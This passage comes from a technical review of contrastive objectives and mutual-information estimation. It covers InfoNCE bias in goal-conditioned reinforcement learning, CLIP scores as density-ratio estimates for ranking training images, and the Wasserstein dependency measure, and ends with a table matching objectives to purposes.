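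The critic learns from runs in which the agent pursued many different goals, so its probabilities describe the agent's average behaviour across those goals, not its behaviour when it aims for g. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that a version of the method converges, but that version has to discard some training examples.

With InfoNCE, the arbitrary factor depends on the action if the candidates are future states, which can lead the agent to choose the wrong action. In the same example, if the factor is 0.1 for the better action and 1 for the other, the exponentiated scores are 2 and 5, and the agent picks the worse action. *Contrastive Difference Predictive Coding* (Zheng, Salakhutdinov and Eysenbach, 2023) avoids this by training the agent's choice of action on a softmax over goals, in which the factor cancels.

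They also use the ratio to learn from less data. Their loss combines the next state with random states, each weighted by the critic's estimate of how likely the agent is to reach it later, so training doesn't have to wait to see which states a run reaches. In small problems with a finite number of states, this was up to 1,500 times more sample-efficient than the standard contrastive loss. The weights also have a ceiling. Each is N times a softmax probability over N states, so it cannot exceed N even when the true ratio is larger.

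### CLIP as a density-ratio estimator

Uchiyama and colleagues weight training images by how well they fit a prompt. They also use CLIP's scores to estimate how much an image changes the distribution of texts, measured by the KL divergence of p(text | image) from p(text). The average of this divergence over images is the mutual information between images and texts.

To estimate the divergence from a sample of texts, one calculates the softmax of the scores over the sample, averages the scores with those weights, and subtracts the logarithm of the unweighted average of the exponentiated scores. The result equals the logarithm of the number of texts minus the entropy of the softmax, so with 10,000 texts the estimate cannot exceed about 9.2 nats. The formula in the paper differs from this one by an extra factor inside the logarithm.

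Uchiyama and colleagues use the divergence to rank images. In a standard captioning dataset, the images with the lowest values showed similar scenes, such as sports, while those with the highest values were more varied. Selecting training data by this measure gave results competitive with an established filtering method. Ranking only requires the errors to be similar across images, which is much easier to satisfy than estimating each value accurately.

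### Replacing mutual information with a Wasserstein distance

Ozair and colleagues replace mutual information with the Wasserstein dependency measure, which uses the Wasserstein distance where mutual information uses the KL divergence. The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

For example, let X be a or −a with equal probability, where a > 0, and let Y be a copy of X. The mutual information is ln 2 for every a. Making the variables independent requires moving half of the probability a distance of 2a, so the Wasserstein measure is a. If the two values are 0.01 and −0.01, the measure is only 0.01. A tiny but reliable difference can therefore produce large mutual information and a small Wasserstein measure.

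To stop encoders from relying on a few small differences, Ozair and colleagues added a penalty to InfoNCE that discourages the critic's score from changing faster than the distance between its inputs. The penalty makes it harder for the network to identify the positive pair by exaggerating one small difference, which pushes it to represent more of the data.

Ozair and colleagues tested this on pairs of images made of several stacked characters, each from a different alphabet, where the second image showed the next letter of each alphabet. With 50,000 training pairs, ordinary InfoNCE learned one or two characters almost perfectly but did much worse with three. They point out that e^I is 2,860 for two characters and 137,280 for three, more than the number of training pairs. Their loss also did worse as characters were added, but more gradually.

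Small gradients may also be part of the explanation. With 64 candidates, once a model recognises two of the characters, there is only about a 2% chance that any negative also matches, so little gradient remains for learning the others. With nine characters, or 34.4 nats, both losses were far from perfect.

The Wasserstein measure depends on a choice of distance between inputs, and Ozair and colleagues used Euclidean distance. Rescaling the data changes this measure but not mutual information. The penalty only approximates the constraint on the critic, and Ozair and colleagues blame such approximations for the remaining drop in performance.

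### Matching the objective to the purpose

The table assumes that anyone who certifies or reports a value computes it on pairs that the model did not train on.

| Purpose | Suitable objective | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Certify a lower bound for any distribution | InfoNCE, minus a margin for sampling error | The value cannot exceed ln K, and no method can reliably exceed about 2 ln N |
| Certify a lower bound when H(X) is known | H(X) minus the conditional cross-entropy and a sampling margin | The bound fails if the assumed H(X) is too high |
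| Report an estimate of a large value | Difference of entropies, or a plug-in estimate from a loss that fixes the scale of the ratio | The error can have either sign, and the sample may not reveal it |
| Train on fixed data | Conditional cross-entropy | The model spends capacity on unimportant detail |
| Train on a learned target | Entropy of a small code minus the predictor's cross-entropy | Symbols fall out of use, and the code carries at most the logarithm of their number |
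| Train an encoder without modelling the data | InfoNCE with many or hard negatives | The gradient fades once the choice becomes easy |
| Rank candidates for one item | InfoNCE | Scores for different items are not comparable |
| Compare pairs across items | Binary loss, or InfoNCE with an anchor class | A critic with few parameters may not be able to put all items on one scale |
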